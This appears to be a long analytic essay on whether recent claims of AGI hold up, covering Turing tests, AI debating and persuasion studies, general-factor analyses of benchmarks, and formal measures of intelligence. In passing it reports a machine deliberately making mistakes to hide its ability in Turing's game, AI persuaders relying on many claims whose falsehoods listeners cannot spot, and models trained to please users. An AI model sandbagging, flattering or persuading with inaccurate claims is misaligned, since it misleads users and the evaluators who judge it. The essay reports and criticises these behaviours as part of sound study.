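In September 2026, OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less tentative, writing "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI in a post on X, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces.

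Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as AGI Society points out. In the rest of his post, Huang says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors sold by Nvidia, that it took four years to get there from ChatGPT, and that another 400,000 processors are coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had already made the announcement once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had also recently called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless.

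Astra's results are better evidence than either statement. The Tribune gives OpenAI's own figures, which include 98 percent on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on a test of computer use. These are strong results in very different kinds of work. Because they come from one model, they partly address the worry about combining the achievements of several. The results are also uneven, since the model failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks.

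Within days OpenAI disclosed a more striking result, a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had not yet independently checked it when the AGI Society wrote its assessment. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that Astra, the model Brockman and Huang were talking about, could have found it.

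## What a philosophical debate with a machine can show

Descartes chose speech as his first sign of reason, and people have often proposed talking to a machine to find out whether it can think. Conversation is a convenient test of general ability because it can turn to any subject, so engineers can't prepare a machine for every question.

How much a good conversation proves depends on the examiner's questions and the standard for success. A machine might pass for a human, change its listener's mind, or argue soundly. These are different achievements, and sound argument is the hardest to measure.

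### Turing's game and the oral examination

Turing first described his imitation game with people only. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

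In Turing's imitation game, typing hides voice and appearance, and the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet and takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum, getting it wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would give it away. So the game sometimes rewards a machine for hiding what it can do. Turing accepts that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he sees no need to worry about that if a machine succeeds.

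A less famous passage in Turing's paper is closer to a debate. Professor Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of what it thought and felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already play the imitation game with only one witness, in the oral examination or viva voce, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

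In Turing's example, the candidate's sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The candidate says that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

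Someone who had only memorised the sonnet could fail at the first question. The answers require some knowledge of metre, flattery, Dickens and ordinary usage, and the last one defends an earlier claim against a counterexample. Block's look-up table could still pass, but it is a very poor explanation of how a real candidate answers.

### Passing for a human

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a simplified game in which each interrogator talked to only one witness. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real humans and 22 percent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

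The full game is harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 such games, played by psychology students and people recruited online. Games were again limited to five minutes, and a typical one had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time.

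That result depended on GPT-4.5 being prompted to act as an introverted nineteen-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words, and doesn't know much about the world. Without this persona, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in only 36 percent of games. They were therefore right in 64 percent, which is still within Turing's limit, though about 25 years later than he predicted.

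The game mostly tested manner. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Without a persona, GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They add that superficial tricks alone cannot explain a win, because the model has to seem more human than an actual person. That is a good reason to respect the result, but a model may still win just by having a better style if interrogators judge mainly by style.

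Philosophical writing doesn't necessarily remove this problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and three colleagues trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on most of Daniel Dennett's work (15 books and 269 articles, according to The Splintered Mind's *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, 2025). For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model without choosing the best, and asked readers to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

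Twenty-five experts on Dennett succeeded 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80. If an expert either recognises Dennett's answer, with probability *k*, or guesses blindly, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/5 = 0.51,

so *k* is about 0.39. On this simple assumption, the experts really recognised Dennett about two times in five. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, while 98 ordinary participants were near chance. On two questions, the experts preferred at least one of the machine's answers to Dennett's own.

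GPT-3 was weak by later standards, and hardly anyone would call it a general system. If it could fool specialists about half the time, then writing a plausible philosophical answer must require much less than general ability. The readers also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which Turing's examiner relied on.

### What philosophy adds to conversation

In a real debate people can ask that second question, but they have no answer key to check the answers against. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has the true answer or an accepted way to find it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Whether people have free will is a standard example. The researchers think it is easier to agree on whether an argument is good than on whether its conclusion is true, especially when the judges know what both sides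 have already said.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob objects that the view fails when the amounts of good are infinite. The objection is sensible, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases. So Bob has to keep track of Alice's commitments and also his own, since she may use his against him later.

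Bob may also need to invent a counterexample. If Alice defines a lie as a false statement, he can reply that an honest mistake is not a lie. She might then define it as a false statement that the speaker believes is false. Bob now needs a different counterexample, such as a man who tells the police that his friend has left town. The man believes the friend is still there, but the friend has just left. He seems to have lied, although what he said was true. Bob couldn't have known he would need this example until Alice revised her definition.

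Alice must then decide whether to concede. A debater who always concedes, or never does, isn't following the argument. This matters for language models because, as Cooper and colleagues note, developers may train them to please their users. A good debater can also follow a change of subject, such as from lying to the reliability of memory or the law of perjury.

These demands suggest that a philosophical debate does draw on many capacities in unpredictable combinations (premise 1). This doesn't yet show that only a general system can meet the demands.

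### A debater built from narrow parts

IBM's Project Debater, begun in 2012, was a serious attempt to build a debater out of separate tools. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain in *An autonomous debating system* that a single model seemed implausible for such a varied task, so they divided the work among four modules. One searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence. Another held general arguments that people had written or edited, such as the argument that bans create black markets. A third handled rebuttal, and the last removed repetitions, grouped the arguments by theme and fitted them into a speech template.

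The rebuttal module began by listing claims the opponent might make. It then transcribed the opponent's speech, checked which of those claims had come up, and responded to each. It also had some stock replies to words such as "harmful". Rebuttals made up only about 11 percent of what the system said.

In February 2019, Project Debater argued in public against the champion debater Harish Natarajan that governments should subsidise preschools. Two years later it had yet to win a debate, according to Nature Asia. But paid raters who read speeches without knowing who had produced them scored its opening speeches close to those of human experts across 78 topics. On 50 topics, the raters' agreement that its overall performance was decent averaged at least 4 out of 5.

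A collection of narrow tools can hold a respectable formal debate. Project Debater did this, but it couldn't draft a contract or play chess, and nobody would have mistaken it for AGI. On a proposal to increase the use of artificial insemination, it brought up arguments about livestock. When the topic was whether to subsidise athletes, it gave several arguments about injuries and illness but only partly addressed the subsidy. Each argument was relevant to some word in the motion, but no component of the system understood what the dispute was about.

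A philosophical debate would expose this weakness sooner, because a new distinction or an invented case would not be on the list of expected claims. Slonim and colleagues presumed that no single system trained end to end could easily debate. Language models have since made that judgement outdated, at least for persuasion.

### Persuading people and arguing well

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a debater or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat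 about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Much of that advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Listeners could hardly tell when a claim was false.

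In philosophy, making many claims is usually a fault, because one good counterexample can refute a definition and thirty-six further remarks would only hide it. Persuasiveness is therefore a poor measure of an argument's quality. The AI systems' persuasive effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

The tie is still impressive, because it means that an AI system without its advantage in speed could match some of the world's best debaters at persuading strangers. But the AI debated only members of the public, never the expert debaters, and the public had no particular reason to look for the weakest step in its argument. The debates were also about policy rather than philosophy.

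### Judging the arguments themselves

Cooper and colleagues tried to measure the quality of arguments more directly. They collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other fields, and rated each on criteria including how central its target was, how strongly it undermined that target, and how much of the critique was irrelevant.

One of the positions is a joke argument that moral conclusions can follow from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because reporting a moral belief is not the same as making a moral claim. A better critique points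 to the second premise, since saying that all her beliefs are true implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 and called it devastating.

This was one of the model's largest errors, so it isn't typical of its judgement. When models ranked critiques of the same position, GPT-5 had the lowest weighted error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this kind of reasoning develops mainly in training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, good results in mathematics are weak evidence of philosophical ability.

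These figures need some caution because one person, Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, and the models' errors are measured against her ratings. Bad critiques in the collection were often machine-written, so a model could score well partly by detecting that style. Spotting bad objections is also only one part of debating.

Professional philosophers have also judged models' writing, mostly informally. Leiter Reports' *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025) reports that the philosopher Jason Bridges asked GPT-5 for a 1,000-word essay against T. M. Scanlon's theory of morality, and answers the question in its title with "A lot, it appears." Schwitzgebel was less impressed. He wrote in July 2026 that "Human experts think differently and better than LLMs", in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Some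 readers disagreed, and one who referees papers suspected that many submissions already contained substantial help from AI, because the latest models were so capable in certain subfields.

Graham Harman reported in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that the papers he suspects of being AI-written have faults that would get them rejected anyway. In one, at least half the sentences were little more than lists. But he would probably credit a good machine-written paper to a person, so his experience can't show how good the best ones are.

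Blind judging of openly machine-written work would avoid this. The *AI Philosophy Competition* partly does so, with a panel that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves judging essays written mainly by AI. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and results are due at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the judges lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where models may do better. Entrants may also guide the AI, so a prize would partly reflect their own skill. Judging essays also doesn't test how well an AI replies to an opponent, as a debate would.

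### Familiar questions and short exchanges

Philosophers have published their arguments for centuries, so it is hard to tell whether a machine debating philosophy is reasoning or recalling what they wrote. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes every current language model as containing a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, including informal commentary. It also reports that Google searches failed to find many of the models' more striking phrases. That counts against simple copying, but a search for exact words would miss a published argument that the model had reworded.

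People also learn philosophy from books, and most good papers combine existing ideas, so a machine shouldn't fail just because it does the same. The debate should test whether the machine can still argue after the familiar arguments are exhausted, but a short conversation may never reach that point.

Short exchanges also hide inconsistency. A debater who makes *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of claims to keep consistent. Six claims make 15 pairs, and forty make 780. If one pair in 200 conflicts, a debater will usually appear consistent after six claims but will have made about four contradictions after forty. Human philosophers contradict themselves too, so a long test would have to compare the machine with people under the same conditions.

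### From debating to other tasks

A machine that debates very well might still be unable to read an X-ray, remember next month what it learned today, or sort out a late delivery to a building site. Turing ruled out practical demonstrations so that a machine's body would not count against it. But that rule also excludes cognitive work that requires looking at things, learning over a long period, or dealing with events as they happen.

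An employer who meets a brilliant human debater will assume that she can learn the office booking system, because people who argue well usually can. A machine's success in debate, like its success in examinations, supports that kind of inference much less. A debate can therefore support the part of premise 2 that concerns debating, but the claim that the system matches people at most cognitive tasks needs separate evidence.

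### A harder test

A better test design could remove some of these weaknesses. For example, several machines and several professional philosophers could each debate the same trained opponent. The question would be one that has been written about as little as possible, such as whether someone who pays to have a grudge erased from memory has forgiven anyone. The organisers would keep it secret until the first session. Each candidate would have four one-hour sessions over two weeks, with equal limits on the length and speed of messages, and everyone could keep notes.

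The opponent tries to lead the candidate into a contradiction. In the first session he gets it to agree that forgiving requires remembering the wrong. In the third he describes a woman with dementia who greets her old enemy warmly, and invites the candidate to call this forgiveness. A good candidate would notice the conflict without help. It would then either refuse to call it forgiveness, or withdraw the earlier claim and work out what else has to change.

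At other points the opponent alleges contradictions that don't exist, to catch candidates that give way under pressure. A candidate's score could be the share of sound objections it concedes minus the share of unsound objections it concedes. A candidate that concedes 90% of sound objections and 80% of unsound ones would score 0.1. One that concedes 60% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones would score 0.5, although it admits fewer of its real mistakes.

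An editor rewrites all the messages in one plain style, since judges can often recognise a model's prose. Philosophers who don't know which candidates are machines then grade the transcripts. They mark individual moves, such as an objection, an invented case or a concession, and don't say who sounded human or whose conclusion they prefer.

Finally, every candidate gets a task in another field that uses what the debate established. It might have to design a psychological experiment that separates forgiving from forgetting, then analyse results that include some faulty data. If machines that debate well also do about as well on this task as people with similar debating scores, skill in debate is some guide to their other abilities. If they do much worse, the employer's assumption about human debaters doesn't apply to them. To find out, the organisers would need many such tasks and a new question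 each time, because anything they published could end up in the next model's training text.

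## Whether there is one general ability or many separate ones

People who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at others, and an employer who trusts a brilliant debater to learn the booking system is relying on this. If a single ability underlies all such work, "general intelligence" refers to a real property. Improving it would improve performance everywhere, and a few well-chosen tests would be enough to measure it. If there is no such ability, the phrase refers to an average, much as a cost-of-living index averages the prices of bread, rent and petrol. An average can be useful, but nobody can infer from it how a system will do at a task that wasn't included.

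### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that one hidden quantity, the general factor or *g*, accounts for this. In its simplest form the model is

*xⱼ* = *λⱼg* + *sⱼ*.

Here *xⱼ* is a person's score on test *j*, in standard deviations above or below the average, and *g* is the person's score on the general factor, on the same scale. The loading *λⱼ* is how strongly the test score depends on *g*. The term *sⱼ* covers everything specific to that test, including luck on the day.

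Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on *g*, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a jigsaw test 0.5. People whose *g* is two standard deviations above the mean will average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary but only 1.0 in jigsaws. If the specific parts of the scores are independent of one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56 and arithmetic and jigsaws at 0.35. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that *g* explains, which is 64 percent for vocabulary and 25 percent for jigsaws. Researchers work backwards from the correlations they observe to the loadings.

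*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the evidence on general ability in humans. One common method estimates a general factor as the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so the factor isn't an accident of one set of questions. It also predicts success in education and at work.

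Psychologists disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman suggested a mental energy, and others have suggested the speed of nerve signals or a particular network in the brain. But Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small independent processes and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250, and their scores correlate at about 0.5, although no process is used in every test. A more recent theory holds that abilities begin separately and help one another grow. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, which makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the well-established statistical regularity, called *g*, from the unestablished claim that *g* is a cause.

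### The general factor in AI models

Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though he could find only 42 percent of the possible scores. His main analysis uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, and the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variance. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found about 66 percent in a sample of 591 models. Correlations this strong help explain why a single number, such as Epoch's capability index, can summarise many benchmarks reasonably well.

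Part of the 90 percent arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 percent, which still indicates a strong general factor.

The rise and fall in his title appear when he compares models released within short periods. The first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among those from April to September 2024. After September 2024, when the reasoning models arrived, the share drops to 64 percent on a smaller set of four benchmarks. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained larger models of the same type on more text, so every ability improved together. Then they began to specialise. Some tuned models for programming or connected them to tools,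 and others trained them to reason at length before answering. He concludes that AI is developing towards a wider variety of abilities, a "society of minds", rather than towards AGI.

The fall is less certain than the title suggests. The 92 and 77 percent figures come from seven models each, and the period after September 2024 has only four. A second factor is not statistically significant in any of Krakauer's tests. When he adds models one by one to the four-benchmark set without discarding the old ones, the first component stays above 90 percent. Some of the drop may also reflect higher scores, which rose from an average of 59 percent to 80 percent between the two periods. As models near the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, so luck matters more and correlations can weaken even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

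Krakauer also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, what remains of the scores is mostly negatively correlated, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the mean is no evidence of that. His five benchmarks load almost equally on the factor, so the remainders for each model have to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always sum to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whatever they measure. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, as in people.

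Even if the factor is weakening, models aren't necessarily becoming less general. Suppose one early model scores 30 on both mathematics and programming, and another scores 40 on both. Of two later models, one scores 95 on mathematics and 85 on programming, and the other scores 85 on mathematics and 95 on programming. The correlation between the two subjects has gone from perfectly positive to perfectly negative, even though both later models are far better at each subject than either early one.

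### From a factor to a mechanism

A general factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, so it can't show that any one of them works by a single general mechanism. If three companies each sold a box of four unconnected programs, for translation, chess, arithmetic and recognising photographs, the richest company might make the best version of all four and the poorest the worst. Scores on the four tasks would then correlate almost perfectly across the boxes, and one factor, the companies' budgets, would explain nearly all the variation, although each box would still be a collection of narrow tools. Conversely, a thousand copies of one general machine would all get the same scores, so there would be no differences from which to extract a general factor.

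Real models have something like the budgets in this example. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that found models' abilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used in training. Companies also train on much of the same text and tune their models towards the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer knows this, and thinks the best evidence that the factor is more than a statistical effect is that it remains strong among models released within a few months of each other. Release date therefore can't fully explain the factor, but models from the same month can still differ greatly in size and cost.

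Ilić and Gignac proposed calling the factor they found general *achievement*, because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. To find a shared mechanism, a researcher would have to study a single model, for example by disabling parts of it and recording whether its abilities fail together or one at a time. Neurologists learned in a similar way, from patients with brain injuries, that language and reasoning can be impaired separately.

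### Legg and Hutter's measure

It is also possible to define general intelligence without assuming a single ability behind it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they turned "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

- *Υ*(*π*) is the intelligence of the agent *π*. An agent is any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
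- *μ* is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or an examination.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes *μ* on a chosen universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

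Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count most toward its score.

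The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess takes many bits to describe, and so counts for little, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. A crude program scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, and usually repeating the best one. That is the right order for a measure of generality, but the weighting also has a drawback. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on the few below that. Describing a law office presumably takes far more than 100 bits, so an agent could score very well and be useless in one. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, since human brains are specialised for human senses.

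No one can calculate the score exactly, because establishing *K*(*μ*) requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually stop with the right description. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is an attempt to get around this problem. It acknowledges that the original measure is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

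The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it has a translating program, so changing the machine changes *K* by no more than the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter found this limit reassuring, but an environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so a difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that does nothing can earn almost the highest score any agent can get if the reference machine is chosen to favour it. Such a machine gives enormous weight to one world, which behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but gives no further reward once the agent acts. That world dominates the sum that determines the score. The same construction works for every agent that a computer could run. Hutter had helped to invent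 the measure, and the paper concludes that it is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and a defender of the measure can reply that a sensible choice gives sensible rankings. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested using the universal machine with the fewest states, which would settle the choice by convention. But Leike and Hutter describe a failed mathematical search for a uniquely natural machine, and they know of no other solution. The measure therefore has meaning only relative to a distribution of tasks, as Majumdar found for "human-level". Here too, "general" refers to an average, though one over a vast range of tasks.

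### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, who include the sceptic Gary Marcus, compare AI with people instead of measuring it across all computable worlds. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the general factor and test ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. They count a total of 100 as AGI.

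| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means keeping new information from recent experience. A typical question is what the system discussed with someone yesterday. Retrieval means recalling what the system already knows, quickly and without inventing things. Both models scored zero on avoiding invention.

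The totals depend on choices that the theory doesn't settle. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor skills, so a model that earned 80 percent on the cognitive half and nothing on the other would score 40 percent overall. Aguilera Briones accepts that the theory stops proponents from inventing a list of abilities, but observes that they still decide how to adapt the human tests, weight the abilities and combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

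The theory may also fit machines poorly, because it describes how people differ and machines may differ in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues put arithmetic and calculus together under mathematics. In Krakauer's data, once he had removed the general factor, school arithmetic grouped with programming, while competition mathematics grouped with graduate science. His sample is too small to support a better list than the ten abilities, but it gives some reason to doubt that a list made for people divides machines' abilities correctly.

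### Averages and missing abilities

The strong general factor is compatible with the same models' uneven profile because factor analysis ignores how hard a test is for all models together. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 1, 2 and 3 at remembering last week's conversations. The scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, yet all three models have practically no memory. If they had all scored zero on the memory test, it would have dropped out of the analysis because it would have shown no differences between them. A general factor therefore cannot reveal a gap like the one in long-term storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

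An average score falls only slightly when one ability is missing. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would suffer from a form of amnesia. For example, an office using it would have to explain every client to it again each morning.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses that nothing can really make up for. He proposes the generalised mean of the *n* scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*:

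*Mₚ* = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ)/*n*]^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, it gives more weight to low scores, becoming the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's own index averages *Mₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this index, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent, compared with ordinary averages of 27 and 58 (his total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the table's).

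His objection is a good one, but the new figures are fragile. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. With one hundredth, it would be about 39 percent. The choice is arbitrary, because no memory test could distinguish a system that remembers a millionth of what a person does from one that remembers a hundredth. Fourati also notes that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but those percentages measure different things and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

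Strict means also give the wrong answer about some people. An adult who has been blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero on the geometric mean, even with full marks for everything else. She couldn't reach 100 on the ordinary average either. Yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A missing ability matters more when more work depends on it, and a person who can't form new memories will fail at far more jobs than one who can't see. A formula that treats the ten abilities alike can't account for this, which is a good reason to publish the whole profile alongside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

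People and machines can also work around a missing ability. Many systems make up for poor storage by rereading a very long record of earlier work, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, because rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Krakauer takes the opposite view of tools, comparing testing a model without them to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down.

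Both have a point, and which is closer to right depends largely on the length of the job. For an afternoon's work, a model that rereads its notes may do as well as one that remembers. Over several months the notes grow, and the system has to pick out the ones that still matter, which is a large part of what human memory does. Models newer than GPT-5 would probably score higher on several of the ten abilities, but their scores for memory storage would depend heavily on whether the tester let them keep notes. A tester who allows notes should also allow them for the people in the comparison.

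## Whether abilities arrive gradually or in jumps

If the abilities that make up general intelligence arrived together in one jump, the threshold would fall on a particular date, contrary to premise 5. A sudden rise in test scores does not establish such a jump, because scores can rise suddenly while a system improves steadily. A system can also change abruptly inside while its scores rise smoothly.

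### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task such as preparing a company's accounts has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.97 | 21.8% |
| 0.98 | 36.4% |
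| 0.99 | 60.5% |

Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than half a percentage point to the success rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 24 points. A tester who looked only at finished accounts would see almost no progress for a long time, then a great deal.

Going from 0.90 to 0.99 in this example means making a tenth as many mistakes, so the improvement is larger than it looks. The example also assumes that the system can't repair a mistake. Suppose it still gets one step in ten wrong, but learns to check its work and fixes nine mistakes out of ten. Its effective accuracy is now 0.99, and it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. This system has gained a new ability, perhaps suddenly, yet it gets the same final score as one that gradually became more careful. A tester would have to look at the individual steps to tell the two apart.

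### Abilities that appear only in large models

Whether abilities arrive gradually or in jumps became a practical question when companies began to build much larger language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further growth might bring more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as typical cases. On these tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, and larger ones did much better.

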